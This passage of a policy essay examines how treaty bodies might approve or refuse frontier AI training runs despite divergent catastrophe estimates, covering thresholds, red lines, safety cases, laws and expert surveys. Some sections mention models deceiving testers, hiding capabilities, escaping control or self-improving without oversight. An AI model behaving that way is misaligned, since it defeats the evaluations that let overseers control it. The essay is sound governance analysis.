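The philosopher Huw Price puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the danger of AI. He argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Doctors in an emergency room investigate many suspected heart attacks that turn out to be nothing, because missing a real one is so much worse. Criminal courts accept the opposite error and let some guilty people go. With AI, wrongly dismissing a catastrophe would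 be by far the worse mistake. Price also argues that risk managers commonly use contested probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative assessments, and that there is no alternative to them when doing nothing is itself a choice.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000. Engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed for the official inquiry put it at about one in 100. All 24 earlier flights had returned safely, but there was a 79 percent chance of that even if the engineers were right, so the record was little help in deciding between the two figures. NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights by the end of the programme, which means the engineers were about right. Price can fairly say that a rough expert estimate was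 worth more than an official target.

But the engineers who tried to stop the launch relied on data, not on that figure. The data suggested that the rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold, and the forecast for the next morning was below freezing. Managers could have examined that argument but chose to override it. The case supports listening to experts who can explain a danger, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want, much more than it supports acting on a percentage alone.

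Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk for a technology that threatens the species. A government can easily apply a low threshold for investigating a danger, because it can investigate without knowing the danger's size. But to apply the aviation figure to a training run, it would need an estimate accurate enough to show whether the run's risk is above or below one in ten million.

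Narayanan and Kapoor are most worried about governments that multiply a guessed probability by an enormous harm. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, gives an example of such a calculation: if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The multiplication is correct, but nobody could check whether the mathematicians had achieved the reduction. A mathematician misled by such a calculation spends a few years on the wrong problem, but a government might stop AI development. Multiplying a 1 percent risk by the world's population gives more than 80 million expected deaths, enough to justify stopping, even though the 1 percent could be a hundred times too high. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of eternal reward outweighs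 every earthly sacrifice. Price answers that such worries apply only to tiny probabilities and that the ones claimed for AI are far from tiny, but his answer relies on the estimates whose basis Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

A training run may still be dangerous even if estimates of its risk are unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, because they expect restrictions to increase the risk, and to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that if the forecasts are unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either, and that good policies should also help if the risk is high. They had already written that the burden falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That position concerns what governments owe people, and it would need defending even if the forecasts were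 perfect. If nobody can estimate the risk of State A's training run, an approving body still has to decide whether the uncertainty is a reason to approve it or refuse it.

### The authors' later position

The two authors have since relied less on their criticism of forecasts and more on the drawbacks of control. *AI as Normal Technology*, their broader account of AI policy, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, does not try to quantify probabilities. It makes reducing uncertainty a goal of policy and proposes to meet catastrophic risks with resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, objects to labeling some dangers "speculative" and then giving them low priority. The objection is fair, since a danger that is hard to estimate can still be large.

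Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the duty to justify in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026. They consider an intervention more extraordinary, and ask for stronger reasons, if it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated the harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedure. An international body that licensed training runs would clearly act before any harm. It would burden companies that are not directly responsible if the danger is terrorists using their models, but a company that loses control of its own model is directly responsible. If parliaments ratified the treaty, it would not bypass normal procedure.

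They also doubt that licensing would work. Nuclear controls could rely on enriched uranium being hard to obtain, whereas the techniques for building AI are widely known and other countries can match the best models within months. They would rather put the effort into defences that help whoever the attacker is, such as better software patching and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These defences are good answers to misuse, the essay's subject, but would do less to reassure State B if it feared that humans would lose control of the model.

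Narayanan has moved some way towards preventive rules on loss of control. In a September 2026 note, he discussed a fully closed loop, in which AI systems improve themselves with people involved at too few points to keep oversight. He called this arguably a much more important and tractable target for regulation than thresholds based on computing power or harm. A government could regulate such a loop before any disaster happens, and inspectors would look for a process inside a company and would not need to estimate a probability.

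### Acting before anyone agrees

Geoffrey Irving also thinks the evidence will not settle the disagreement in time, and he concludes that governments should pause AI development now. Irving was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute and now holds the same post at the research organisation Resolution. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, published in TIME on 3 October, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent and expects the outcome to be decided in the next two to ten years. He says he is not claiming precision and uses the number to convey that the most fundamental debates about AI safety are still open. Because he expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course, he warns against letting them take over urgent discussions about what to do.

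Irving's figure of 50 percent could be 50 times too high and the probability would still be 1 percent, ten times a limit of one in a thousand. Precision therefore hardly matters to someone who finds his reasons even moderately convincing. But State A's estimate is one in a million, 500,000 times lower than his, and his admission that the debates are unresolved gives State A no reason to change it. The need to act under uncertainty also does not favour a pause in particular, since Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the same uncertainty to recommend resilience. The case for a pause has to rest on Irving's account of how AI systems could kill people and why developers might fail to prevent it, which other governments can examine and dispute.

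Paul Christiano, who runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, said in a lecture quoted in Henry's *Whatever the Odds* (2026) that the danger was plausible enough to prepare for, whether people put the probability at 5, 50 or 90 percent. Henry wants more research into how AI models work internally, and adds that the odds should affect how much to spend on it but not whether to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this. They tolerate estimates used only to signal that some experts consider the risk significant, though they doubt that numbers are good signals. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, once presented her estimate of 15 percent as optimistic, but they would use that word only for a figure about a thousand times lower.

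Their argument is much stronger against a pass-or-fail limit. Suppose an honest assessor thinks a training run most likely carries a risk of one in a million, but sees a 10 percent chance that the pessimists are right and the risk is one in a hundred. Scoring rules reward the assessor for reporting the mean, which is just over one in a thousand. Under a limit of one in a thousand, the approving body must refuse the run. If the assessor gives the pessimists 9 percent instead, the mean falls to about 0.9 in a thousand and the run goes ahead. The assessor has no evidence now available for choosing between the two estimates, though a government setting a budget for safety research could treat them as the same.

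## The case for qualitative judgment and observable limits

Some people who distrust these probabilities still want an international body that can stop a training run. They would have states agree on things that inspectors can observe, such as what a model does in a test, or on arguments that outsiders can examine and dispute. State A and State B could then disagree about the probability of catastrophe and still agree on what would make them stop. These proposals take four main forms: capability thresholds, red lines, safety cases, and refusal until scientists broadly agree that the technology is safe.

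### Capability thresholds

To apply a capability threshold, the approving body would check whether a model can do something dangerous and, if so, whether the developer has the safeguards the agreement requires. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry group, presents such thresholds as a compromise between computing power, which is easy to measure, and risk, which nobody can yet estimate reliably. Aviation regulators could set probabilities because they had data on failures and understood how aircraft fail.

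Tests of capability are still weak evidence of safety. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals for AI treaties, points out that rewording a question can change a model's score considerably, and that nobody can list every dangerous capability in advance. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

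Scholefield and colleagues also discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's argument about tests of biological knowledge. A model that fails such a test probably can't help anyone build a weapon, but a model that passes may not be much help either, because building a weapon takes more than knowledge. Righetti would start with results that would persuade any policymaker, then design a practical test that could produce them. His hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. If beginners succeeded with the model's help and failed without it, a government would find that much harder to dismiss than a percentage.

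Timing is a bigger problem for an approving body, because it has to decide about a training run before there is a model to test. It could extrapolate from smaller models, but particular capabilities are hard to predict. It would be more practical for the body to approve the run in stages, with tests at agreed intervals and the power to stop the run. This works for capabilities that do no harm until someone uses them, such as knowledge of pathogens. It works less well if the danger is that the model deceives its testers or escapes, since the model might do so before the next test.

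### Red lines

A red line is a limit that no safeguard can excuse, so the approving body would check only whether the model had crossed it. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, list five that Western and Chinese scientists proposed in March 2024 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
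- act to increase its own power unduly;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

The list is encouraging because scientists from rival countries agreed on it without assigning any probabilities. But inspectors would find it hard to apply as it stands, because they would need definitions of "unduly", "substantially" and "serious", and two governments could easily propose different ones. The line on power concerns what a system does, which a test before release may not reveal. The line on deception is also hard to test, since a model that deceived people well enough would pass.

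Red lines are also blunt. A model that can help design a biological weapon might be fairly safe in a locked laboratory working on vaccines, but a strict red line would forbid it anyway. State A, which thinks the risk is tiny, would have little reason to give up such a model.

### Safety cases

In a safety case, the developer has to supply the argument, and the approving body checks whether each step holds. Scholefield and colleagues cite Marie Davidsen Buhl and others, who suggest that early safety cases may rely on tests showing that a system lacks some capability, and later ones on mathematical models or proofs. The UK AI Security Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI have published a safety case template for cyberattack risks. A developer might argue that an attack on a power grid takes certain skills, that a set of tests covers those skills, and that the model failed the tests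 even when experts tried to get its best performance. State B could reply that the tests leave out a necessary skill, or that the model was hiding what it could do. This exchange is more useful than a dispute over whether the risk is one in ten or one in a million, because the developer could respond by running another test.

Someone still has to decide when the remaining doubts are small enough. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose proposals Scholefield and colleagues review, want developers to provide positive evidence of safety, as other high-risk industries do. Ideally, a developer would show that it understands how its system reaches its conclusions. Miotti and Wasil accept that no developer can do this yet, and suggest that broader assessments might instead show that risks are below certain levels. The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned from a large group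 of experts, likewise says a safety case should show that a product stays within the regulator's maximum risk thresholds. If those thresholds are probabilities, the safety case has to include the estimate that states could not agree on.

### Refusal until scientists agree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban should stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports going ahead. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

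An approving body following this rule would check the state of scientific opinion, perhaps with a survey or a standing panel, and the state of public opinion. It would not have to decide whether A or B was right. As long as respected experts gave figures as far apart as theirs, there would be no consensus and the body would refuse approval. No other rule discussed here treats the disagreement itself as grounds for a decision, and this suits the problem well if the harm is irreversible and little is lost by waiting. State A would deny that little is lost, and would complain that a determined minority of scientists could block development for decades.

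"Broad" might mean 70 percent of scientists or 95 percent. "Safely" also depends on an unstated number, because two scientists could agree that a project is safe even if one tolerates a one-in-a-hundred risk and the other only one in a million. And since the statement concerns superintelligence, the body would first have to predict whether a particular run could produce it, which scientists also dispute.

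### The probability behind a capability limit

States that agree to limit a capability still have to choose the limit, and that choice depends on their estimates of risk. Suppose states A and B consider refusing any model that raises a novice team's chance of making a dangerous pathogen by more than five percentage points in a controlled trial. State B expects ten teams a year to try, and thinks one success in fifty would lead to a catastrophe. For B, a model exactly at the limit therefore adds a yearly risk of 10 × 0.05 × 0.02, or one in a hundred. State A expects one attempt in a century and thinks one success in a thousand would lead to a catastrophe, so it puts the added yearly risk at one in two million. If both states will tolerate an added yearly risk of one in a thousand, B needs a limit of half a percentage point and A needs no limit at all.

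Agreeing on a limit still helps the states. They can argue about it once, before any company has a model at stake, and an inspector can then apply it without estimating how many terrorists there are. They can also compromise on the number. A limit of two percentage points would be a workable rule even if neither government believed the other's reasoning, whereas an average of their two probabilities would be an estimate that neither believed. But compromising would not make the limit safe. If B is right about the number of attempts, a two-point limit leaves a risk four times what B can tolerate.

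Koessler and colleagues would make the hidden judgment explicit. A regulator or company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map the routes from a model's capabilities to harm and look for the level of capability at which the risk would become unacceptable without extra safeguards. Testers would then use that level as the capability threshold. American nuclear regulators already use risk thresholds in a similar way to help decide which safety measures plants need. Limits set without this step can be too strict. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely it was to do so.

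Under this proposal, risk estimates would inform decisions without determining them. If an estimate exceeded the risk threshold, the developer might have to notify the regulator, who could order more tests, bring in outside evaluators or veto the project. Even if an estimate suggested that a capability threshold allowed too much risk, a company might keep the threshold because the capability was very valuable or the estimate looked unreliable. As estimates improve, decisions could rely on them more.

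This is sensible advice for a national regulator, who can weigh a shaky estimate against other evidence. It helps less when several governments must decide together. One state could dismiss every high estimate as unreliable and another could dismiss every low one, and if the rule were simply to use judgment, neither would have a reason to back down.

### A treaty triggered by computing power

Scholefield and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a proposed treaty. It would place any model trained with more than a set amount of computing under international oversight. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would set and revise that amount. Public evaluators with access to each model's inner workings would examine it at intervals during its development, and auditors would check the developer's security and safety practices. Cloud companies would report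 how much computing each customer used. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states would have to make sure its development paused. Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty would need both the United States and China. When they wrote, China had no official safety institute, though five Chinese institutions together did similar work.

This is close to a working design for an approving body, and inspectors could verify much of it by tracking chips, monitoring data centres and making visits. But the decision to pause depends on what counts as "unacceptable". The institutes could also ask developers for safety cases proving that risks are below "quantified levels", following the precedent of the American limit for damage to a reactor's core, so a company whose model passed every test could still have to defend a probability.

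Even the trigger is disputed, and the proposals for international agreements in the review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000. Experts also disagree about whether to count computing used after the main training, and better algorithms steadily reduce the computing needed for a given capability. Two governments can count operations and get the same answer, but they can't work out from the count how many are too many.

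### What experts told the OECD

Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, researchers from the OECD, Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI asked experts what they thought about thresholds. They invited 379 people, of whom 166 took part, and asked them to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Schuett and colleagues report these averages, among others:

| Statement, in brief | Mean agreement |
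|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| There should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| The lack of reliable risk estimates is a challenge | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to deploy a model | 1.22 |
| Red lines should determine whether development pauses | 0.93 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges | 0.62 |
| Capability thresholds should determine whether development pauses | 0.50 |
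| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |

Outside verification received the highest score of all 98 statements, which favours limits that inspectors can observe. The experts mostly wanted risk thresholds (1.07), but different ones for different harms (1.22), so the negative score for a single risk threshold does not mean they rejected thresholds in general. The average score was exactly zero on whether a breach should lead to a strict decision, such as a ban on deployment. This is roughly the position of Koessler and colleagues, perhaps because two of the three wrote or helped prepare material for the survey. The statement that thresholds should be quantitative had the largest neutral share of any statement, with 32.2 percent neither agreeing nor disagreeing.

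The experts strongly favoured checking before deployment whether a system exceeds a threshold (1.46), were less keen on checking during training (0.83) and were close to neutral on checking before training (0.46), which is when an approving body would make its main decision. About two thirds of those who gave a location lived in the United States, Britain, France or Canada, so the survey is also a poor guide to what China might accept. It did not ask whether thresholds were a suitable tool.

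The OECD and the UK AI Security Institute took up the question again at the Paris summit in 2025, with people from the nuclear and aviation industries, AI companies and the EU's AI Office. According to the OECD's *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, participants thought aviation-style probabilities would be hard to set for AI because the systems are new and keep changing, which leaves few past incidents to learn from, and because they have so many uses that their risks are difficult to estimate. Someone replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing its thresholds. That is a fair answer to the point about novelty, but it doesn't address the range of uses, because a reactor has one main use and its designers know roughly which accidents to worry about. Participants also warned that a precise probability can hide the value judgments behind a threshold.

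### "Acceptable" and "material" in existing rules

Legislators and regulators have already had to put the test into words. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the AI Act. Under Commitment 4, a company specifies its criteria for accepting risk, determines whether the risks from its model "are acceptable", and uses that judgment to decide whether to proceed with developing, selling or using the model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the criteria must include measurable tiers that are based on the model's capabilities and defined in advance. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the tiers include safety margins.

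The code therefore prevents a company from relaxing its standard the week before a release. But CSET points out that each company chooses the level of risk it considers acceptable. Two companies with equally dangerous models could reach opposite decisions and both comply. An approving body could borrow the code's procedure, but it would need a common standard of acceptable risk, which the code doesn't supply.

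*California SB 53* (2025), which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" and sets no numerical probability. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill, the risk is that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to harms including the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* adds damage of at least $1 billion, and lists dangers such as expert-level help with weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human involvement and escape from the developer's control. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

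SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report serious incidents (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It does not require them to get permission to train a model. A vague definition therefore does limited damage, because a company that reads "material" too narrowly mainly discloses too little. If training runs needed approval, that approval would depend on how the word was read. State B would call a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe material, while State A would say that a one-in-a-million chance was not, even though a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive means about 8,000 expected deaths. New York's RAISE Act, in the version that the Future of Privacy Forum compared with SB 53, required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which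 would exclude many risks that seem foreseeable and material.

### How people read "unlikely"

Psychologists have measured how much readers can differ over what such words mean. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses a fixed vocabulary in which "very unlikely" means a probability below 10 percent and "unlikely" one below 33 percent. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 volunteers from a university community 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability its authors intended and the lowest and highest values that would fit.

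One group saw only the words. Another could also consult the panel's table of definitions at any time, and two more saw a numerical range beside each term. Among readers without numbers in the text, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33 percent, the same as for "unlikely" and more than three times the intended maximum. With numbers beside the words, the median fell to 17 percent, still above that maximum. Across the four main terms, adding the numbers reduced the share of best estimates outside the panel's definitions from 53 to 41 percent. The table of definitions alone made only a small difference, so defining a treaty's terms in an annex might not help much either.

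The pattern holds across languages. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, summarises a study with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 responses. Participants read eight sentences from the panel's reports. One group also received the panel's table of definitions, and the other saw a numerical range beside each term. In every sample, people interpreted the statements as closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27 percent of readers understood the terms as the panel did, compared with 40 percent when the numbers were included. The numbers also brought readers of different languages closer together, which matters for a treaty. A separate comparison, *Lost in translation?*, found that Chinese readers' interpretations differed from the panel's definitions much more than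 British readers' did, and varied more from reader to reader.

These were mostly members of the public reading about the climate, and diplomats advised by lawyers would read more carefully. Other findings are more worrying for a treaty on catastrophe. *Lost in translation?* cites research in which people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the outcome was very bad. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* suggests that negative terms such as "unlikely" can make readers doubt that scientists agree or have good evidence.

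Budescu recommends always printing a numerical range beside the word, letting authors narrow that range when the evidence allows, and moving the boundaries closer to how people ordinarily use the words. For catastrophic risk, the boundaries would have to move the other way, toward smaller probabilities. The climate panel's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1 percent, so State A's one in a million would share a label with a risk 9,000 times as high. If treaty negotiators needed a word for risks below one in a thousand, they would have to invent one and define it with the number.

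## How far expert estimates differ, and whether discussion narrows them

Whether a treaty states its limit in words or figures, someone has to judge whether a training run exceeds it, and governments would probably ask experts. The most recent large set of expert answers is in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Its co-authors include Arvind Narayanan, a critic of extinction forecasts.

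In the panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, forecasters estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert's estimates for slow progress were 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. The estimates for rapid progress were 1, 5 and 10 percent, about twelve times as high for 2030 and five times as high for 2050 and 2100.

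A government that wanted one figure would have to decide how likely each scenario is, and the panel's forecasts are less useful for this than they seem. In an earlier wave, the average expert predicted that 23 percent of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched reality. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute first reported this as a probability, then changed the wording after readers objected. The difference matters because someone who was certain that exactly 23 percent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would also be certain that most of the panel would not.

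The institute's highlights give no range around the medians for catastrophe, but they show where forecasters disagree. The median expert saw a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70 percent and the public at 35 percent. Superforecasters are therefore not simply less worried about AI than experts. Much of the disagreement was about whether a disaster would grow until it killed a tenth of humanity. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to take protective measures first, which would make a high probability of harm compatible with a low probability of catastrophe.

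### Other groups and other questions

The main source on how widely AI researchers differ is still a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues and received 2,778 replies. A random 1,321 of the respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. The median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and the middle 90 percent of them from 0 to 70. A numerical criterion of one in a thousand, or one in ten, would fall inside that range.

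People who work on AI safety give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in the field estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median answer was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent. The question did not mention AI, so the figures cover every cause, and respondents disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which in their view might not be bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it. The answers therefore may not show how much attendees disagreed about the future.

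Estimates are much higher when "catastrophe" includes smaller losses. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks and could revise their answers after seeing the group's between rounds. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. Examples of such an outcome were more than $100 billion in losses or more than a million deaths, about an eight-hundredth of the toll in the institute's question. With practical countermeasures, five risks stayed above 10 percent.

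Even so, the two sets of answers are hard to reconcile. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 percent. The institute's experts put a quarter of their 62 percent before 2031, which gives about 16 percent by then for an event with the same financial loss or only 50 deaths. The gap may be partly due to the Delphi list including environmental harm and unemployment, which can cost $100 billion without any single event. The risks also overlap. But a treaty that took its probability from one study and its definition from the other could easily be wrong by a factor of five.

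O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, which criticises the framing of the 2023 survey. Instead of asking for probabilities, they asked an open question, "what worries you most about AI", and sorted the replies by hand. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, concludes "Our survey suggests not". According to Tech Brew (2025), 54 percent of respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks and 9 percent thought the reverse, though they answered in summer 2024, before reasoning models arrived.

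These results conflict with the 2023 survey less than they appear to. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Answers to an open question show which dangers come to mind, but not whether people would put the chance of one they left out at one in twenty or one in a million.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a newer poll about policy, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. People can hold that view whether they put the probability of catastrophe at 1 percent or 50 percent, so the poll shows some agreement about policy but doesn't show that researchers agree about the risk.

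### Estimates from inside the laboratories

Since September 2026, several researchers at frontier companies have published estimates. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that this began when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger replied to him with a figure of more than 10 percent within ten years. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also said at least 10 percent, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. According to a note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

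Others have been less specific. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that September, gave no number but saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

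Williams's estimate implies a hazard of about 33 percent a year. The median estimate from the institute's experts, which assumes rapid progress, implies about 0.2 percent a year until 2030, even though it covers a less extreme event. Both estimates are conditional, but they differ by more than a hundredfold, which is too much for wording alone to explain.

These statements deserve attention because the people who made them see systems that outsiders do not. They are nearly useless as a sample of opinion inside the companies, since a colleague who thought the risk was one in 100,000 had little reason to join in. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* also points out that "10 percent" can be shorthand in a laboratory for enormous uncertainty. An approving body that read it as a measurement would give it a precision the speaker never intended.

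### Who answers, and what the question assumes

Critics of the 2023 survey think the way it was run produced some of the alarm. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects their objections. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, read the questions and declined to answer, objecting that many took the point of view of people already worried about extinction and that some told respondents to assume machines will one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction without naming any mechanism. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noted that the six venues did not include the conferences on AI ethics. Other critics pointed to the surveyors' funding, some of which came from effective altruism, a philanthropic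 movement that has made extinction from AI one of its main concerns.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers most of the complaints about sampling. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. The surveyors paid participants, and 15 percent of the people they contacted took part, compared with 4 percent for the London survey. About 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit because of the question about extinction. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of that question, and the median answer to each was 5 or 10 percent. Women took part less often than men and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but people who had studied in Asia also took part less often and gave higher estimates of the risk.

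AI Impacts' strongest evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5 percent, so a minority of committed worriers can't have produced the headline figure. But this result should trouble an approving body, because 5 percent may be little more than what a cautious person says about something alarming and unfamiliar. AI Impacts argues that the answers still disprove the old assumption that nobody in the field is worried, and that policy rests on guesses about the future in any case. It calls the forecasts rough estimates and would often prefer urgent, dedicated analysis to action on the exact numbers. Dietterich also wants research that assesses each risk carefully.

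A survey's result may depend a lot on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked the audience a version of the 2023 question beforehand. The median answer fell in the band from 40 to 60 percent, about ten times the researchers' median. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are likely to be worried about it already. But the organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered bands instead of letting people give any number, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the earlier survey. Nobody can say how much each of these differences contributed. Two governments that each commissioned an honest survey could therefore get medians of 5 and 50 percent.

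### The 2022 tournament

Surveys collect first reactions. If experts differ mainly because they have never heard each other's best arguments, a long and well-organised discussion should bring them together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For about four months, 169 superforecasters and experts on various dangers made forecasts alone and then in teams, with rewards for explaining them persuasively. On AI, 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts finished with these medians:

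| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 percent of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Few people changed their minds. The best-known result is that the experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters'. The ratio was much larger for nearer dates, about 37 for 2050 and 200 for 2030, and those dates matter most to a body deciding whether a training run may start next month. Individuals differed far more than the two medians did. Excluding a few answers of zero, the middle 90 percent of forecasts for extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent.

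The tournament ended just before the release of ChatGPT, but its medians are close to the 2026 panel's estimates. The superforecasters put the probability that a tenth of humanity would die at 0.73 percent by 2050 and 2.13 percent by 2100, close to what the panel's experts now say for slow AI progress. The AI experts' figures, 5 and 12 percent, are close to what the panel says for rapid progress. Part of the original dispute may have been about how fast AI would advance, though the people and the questions differ too much for the comparison to prove it. If so, events could settle that part.

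Some questions, such as those about 2100, can't be scored in time, so the tournament rewarded forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this method, called reciprocal scoring, to encourage groupthink. In the simplest version, an organiser divides people into two groups that can't communicate and asks each person to predict the other group's median. The organiser can then immediately pay each person according to how close their prediction was. If both groups are trying to work out the truth, a forecaster can usually best predict the other group's answer by trying to work out the truth too.

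The method rewards good research only if forecasters expect the others to find and accept the same evidence. Suppose a biologist has a strong private reason to put a risk at 10 percent but expects the other group's median to be 1 percent. The biologist would earn more by answering 1 percent. Also asking for an honest personal estimate avoids this problem, but nothing rewards that estimate for being accurate. A treaty body that paid its assessors this way might get good predictions of what assessors think instead of good estimates of the risk.

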